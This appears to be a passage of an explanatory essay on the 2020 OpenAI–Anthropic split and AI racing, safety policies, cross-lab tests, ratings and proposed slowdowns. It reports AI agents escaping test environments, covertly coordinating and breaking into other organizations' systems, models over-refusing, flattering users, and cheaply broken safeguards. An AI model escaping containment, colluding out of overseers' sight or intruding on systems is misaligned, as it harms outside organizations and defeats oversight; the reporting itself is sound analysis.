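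These percentages illustrate the incentives and are not estimates for real labs. The model has one winner and at most one disaster, whereas AI labs release many systems and can learn from each other's accidents. It has no customers or regulators, and no team can teach another a safer method. It also assumes all the teams care equally about avoiding disaster, while Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought they would be more careful. But in the model, a careful team that loses has no effect on safety, and Amodei gives a similar reason for keeping Anthropic at the frontier.

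### ChatGPT and the delay of Claude

The best-known evidence that the split sped up the race is a report about ChatGPT's launch. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that, a year earlier, rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. The company released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

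Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he decided to wait. He later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months, because Anthropic was unsure how safe the technology was and did not want to start a race. Claude came out in March 2023, and NDTV reports that Anthropic missed an early lead in the market by waiting.

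If both accounts are right, Anthropic contributed to the race while trying to avoid it. OpenAI could not know how long Anthropic would hold back, so it had reason to act as if a release were close. One outside observer suspected, with only 30 percent confidence, that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that ChatGPT was largely a response to it.

Anthropic probably brought ChatGPT's release forward by months at most. OpenAI already had the underlying model and had been selling access to its predecessors since 2020, so it had good commercial reasons to launch a chatbot anyway. But a few months could matter, because ChatGPT's success put pressure on every other large technology company. That success may also have made OpenAI less stable. Hao told Tech Policy Press that the crisis over Altman's dismissal began with ChatGPT, because the company's quarrels had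 mattered much less before then.

Anthropic relaxed its earlier restraint in 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as a frontier model. Critics say its leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and leave the frontier to others.

### The later breakaways

A founder who worries about AI does not necessarily create a careful lab. Musk helped to start OpenAI partly because he feared what AI might do. He left in 2018 and founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in 2023. The company has one of the weakest safety records in the industry, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

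Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He suggested that it might not release anything until it had made a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful models safer and easier to control. According to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), it had raised at least $1 billion by January 2026 and had not released a model. A lab like this puts little pressure on its rivals to release products, but it also gives them few safety practices to copy.

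Murati's Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025 but soon began losing founders. One left for Meta that year. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of the founding team, returned to OpenAI. Murati reportedly told her staff she had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct. OpenAI said it did not share her concerns and had been planning the hires for weeks.

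A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff thought money was the main reason for the departures. He suspected OpenAI also wanted to spoil its rival's next fundraising round. Kahn and Goldman add that new labs often lack chips and a clear product plan, and that shares in an older lab look safer. Nothing in their report suggests that safety was a reason for going back.

So a split can partly reverse, at least when the parent company is richer than the breakaway. Sutskever also lost a co-founder to Meta. Anthropic is unusual among these companies in having kept all its founders, which may be partly because it started early, raising money and buying chips before competition for researchers became so expensive.

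### How safety policies spread and weakened

The best evidence for Amodei's race to the top is the spread of policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta and xAI now have similar policies. OpenAI probably found the idea harder to ignore because its best-known former employees were promoting it.

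Government pressure, as well as rivalry, led companies to write these safety policies. Companies promised governments at the 2024 summit in Seoul that they would write them, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller versions of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Governments might have asked for something vaguer if no lab had already shown how such a policy could work. But Anthropic's example and government pressure came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

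The later weakening of the policies also spread. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If every lab promises to stop only when the others stop, each can keep its promise while none stops. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also relaxed earlier bans on military work.

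The reviewers found that the companies were readier to copy the documents than to give anyone the power to enforce them. OpenAI's leaders can still overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also wanted measurable thresholds instead of general descriptions, so that outsiders could tell when a model had crossed one.

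Technical safeguards are easier to compare. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

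Both companies from the 2020 split did well, which is encouraging. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so no lab can easily claim that it is impractical. But someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Two careful labs therefore offer limited protection against this kind of misuse while a third leaves its model poorly guarded, and a breakaway that follows their example does not make the third lab's model any safer.

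### Testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, apparently because it was unsure. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions but also got more wrong.

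Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better in their alignment tests. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were much more willing to help with harmful requests. Most models from both companies also sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

These results were useful because each lab had designed its tests independently and could catch habits the other had overlooked. Two teams within one company answer to the same executives and may share the same assumptions, even if they test a model separately. Rivals have more reason to look hard for faults, and a lab that expects its competitor to publish a report in return has some reason not to exaggerate them.

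The exercise was much weaker than the reviews at Los Alamos and Livermore. It covered models people were already using, so neither company could have used its findings to stop the other's release. It was also voluntary, and both companies decided what to test and what to publish.

### Safety staff who move between companies

Researchers carry safety methods from one lab to another when they change jobs. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way in 2026 to run OpenAI's Preparedness team. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, spent a few months at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines, where he is now chief scientist. They also take with them much of what they know about how their former employers make models more capable, even if they keep specific secrets.

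A safety researcher unhappy at OpenAI can do similar work at Anthropic for similar pay and still have access to frontier models. That option may be part of why OpenAI's safety faction kept shrinking after 2020.

Some people who leave one company do not want to join another. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026.

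### Rating the companies

The most detailed comparison of the companies' safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used published documents, test results, news reports and companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

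The table combines the Future of Life Institute's scores for summer 2026 with those from its *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. The last column shows each company's grade for its plans to prevent powerful AI from causing a catastrophe.

| Company | 2025 score | 2026 score | 2026 grade | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
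| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas. OpenAI did best in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. The gap between the two companies' total scores shrank from 0.54 to 0.38 in a year, almost entirely because OpenAI improved. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but the institute also changed its indicators, so small differences between the years may mean little.

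Reviewers gave the two companies the same poor grade on existential safety, the main worry of many who left OpenAI. In their opinion, the breakaway company has no clear advantage there after six years of separate work.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out several limits of the index. Several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, so a panel with other views might have chosen different standards. The evidence is mostly public, which favours companies that write a lot about safety. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and all four scored below 1. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights so customers can add their own controls.

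The index may still influence the companies it grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that it was already affecting discussions inside them, and that few had wanted to answer the survey when it began. As chair, he has an obvious interest in believing the index has influence. A company that dislikes a bad grade can also improve it fairly easily by publishing more, even if it takes no more care.

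Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a narrower rating, an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a fifth that uses common tricks for getting around refusals, and it gives more weight to refusing than to answering. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgment such as bias and manipulation.

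Artificial Analysis tests companies' closed models through the companies' own services, but runs models with published weights on its own machines without added safety filters. This realistically imitates an attacker, who could remove the filters from a downloaded model. The index cannot show whether a company tests its models before release or listens to its safety staff. A model could also refuse every harmful request from users and still do damage while working as an agent inside its developer's systems.

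### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed damage of that kind. During cybersecurity tests, AI agents from each company had escaped their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's reportedly got into three companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. She adds that Reuters found monitoring was off during some earlier OpenAI tests. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that details emerging in August showed OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before the attack.

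The number of organizations involved is a poor guide to which company did worse. Amodei has described Anthropic's incidents as less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, though he is not a neutral judge. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to the companies, with 29 signing a letter to OpenAI and 22 signing one to Anthropic. They asked each company how its agents had got out and how it was supervising them.

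These were the two highest-rated companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers evidence collected through June 3. The incidents show that a company can get good marks for policies and openness and still have a serious containment failure. They do not prove that the ratings were wrong, since a company that runs demanding tests has more chances to discover that its agents can escape, and a careless lab might have had a similar escape without noticing.

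The 2020 split changed who ran the labs more than it changed the technology they were building. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate managers and systems, but both train agents to pursue goals persistently, and both underestimated what those agents would do in a test. This weakens the argument that separate labs protect the public by making different mistakes.

### Asking for help to slow down

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help slow AI development if that became necessary. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. It asks for an international effort to develop the technical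 and legal means to control the pace, but does not call for an immediate slowdown.

People from both sides of the 2020 split signed the letter. They include Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, who had all left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who run research at OpenAI. Leike and Schulman also signed. Despite the split, they agreed about the danger. But signing a letter is much easier than delaying a model, and the signers were volunteers, so the letter cannot show what most employees think.

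The signatories described the same problem that appears in the racing model, writing that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that nobody was willing to stop alone. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing a way to coordinate without waiting for the government.

In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) describes the idea as gaining support. The leaders' earlier relations had given little reason to expect this agreement. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), Emily Chang asked Amodei how the public could trust rivals to cooperate on existential risk when he and Altman had seemed unwilling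 to hold hands on stage at a summit in India. Amodei blamed the summit's poor organization.

Amodei also told Chang how he thought cooperation could work without universal trust. The trustworthy companies would adopt good standards first, and once most of the industry had done so, the rest would have little choice but to follow. This is plausible for practices that customers or regulators can see, but much less convincing for the speed of research inside a lab, because a company could gain an advantage by secretly continuing at full speed.

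### Limits that rivals could check

A slowdown therefore needs something the companies can measure. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time.

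Their suggested measure, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction. It is attractive for this purpose because labs can calculate it precisely, and it has usually fallen as developers made their models larger and trained them on more data.

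Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs also improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push labs to use more reinforcement learning.

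Both sides in this disagreement argued about the work itself and offered evidence and reasons, which compares well with how executives argued at OpenAI in 2020. But publishing such figures also lets rivals see how far ahead or behind they are, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more of this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. They also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement. Labs that want to limit one another have to share information that would help them compete if the agreement failed.

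### The antitrust suit

On September 18, six days after the chief executives endorsed a slowdown, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the coordination began to take shape with the July letter.

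The plaintiffs argue that the law forbids rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House to regulate AI. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem, writing in his September essay that it would help if the US government mediated safety talks between the labs or at least enabled them.

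A court may well decide that four executives who publicly support the same idea have not made an agreement. But an effective joint slowdown would probably need a schedule, a way to check that everyone was keeping to it, and a penalty for cheating. Each of these would make it look more like the kind of agreement the plaintiffs describe. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about letting safety staff talk to their counterparts at other companies.

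A single company can slow down without a competitor's permission. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, and Anthropic later put off its next training run. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, the company's leaders could have slowed both groups' work with one decision, though nothing in OpenAI's history suggests that they would readily have made it.

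Keeping the two groups together would also not have ended the race. Google DeepMind was already competing with OpenAI in 2020, and Chinese labs would have entered anyway. But the split gave OpenAI another strong rival and added one more company that any agreement between labs has to include.

### Governments as a substitute for agreement

A government can slow several companies at once without asking them to agree with one another. In 2026, the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over concerns about cyberattacks. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed what the model could do. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. The delays were short, but neither company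 had to worry that the government was holding back only one of them.

In early December, members of Congress were considering three bills that would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

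A licensing law would give the government power over AI models similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power over reactors. It would also make the number of American labs matter less, because no company could get ahead by releasing a model before the regulator had approved it. Research inside the labs could still advance quickly unless the law also covered training and internal use. Congress had passed none of the bills, and foreign labs could keep developing models whatever it decided.
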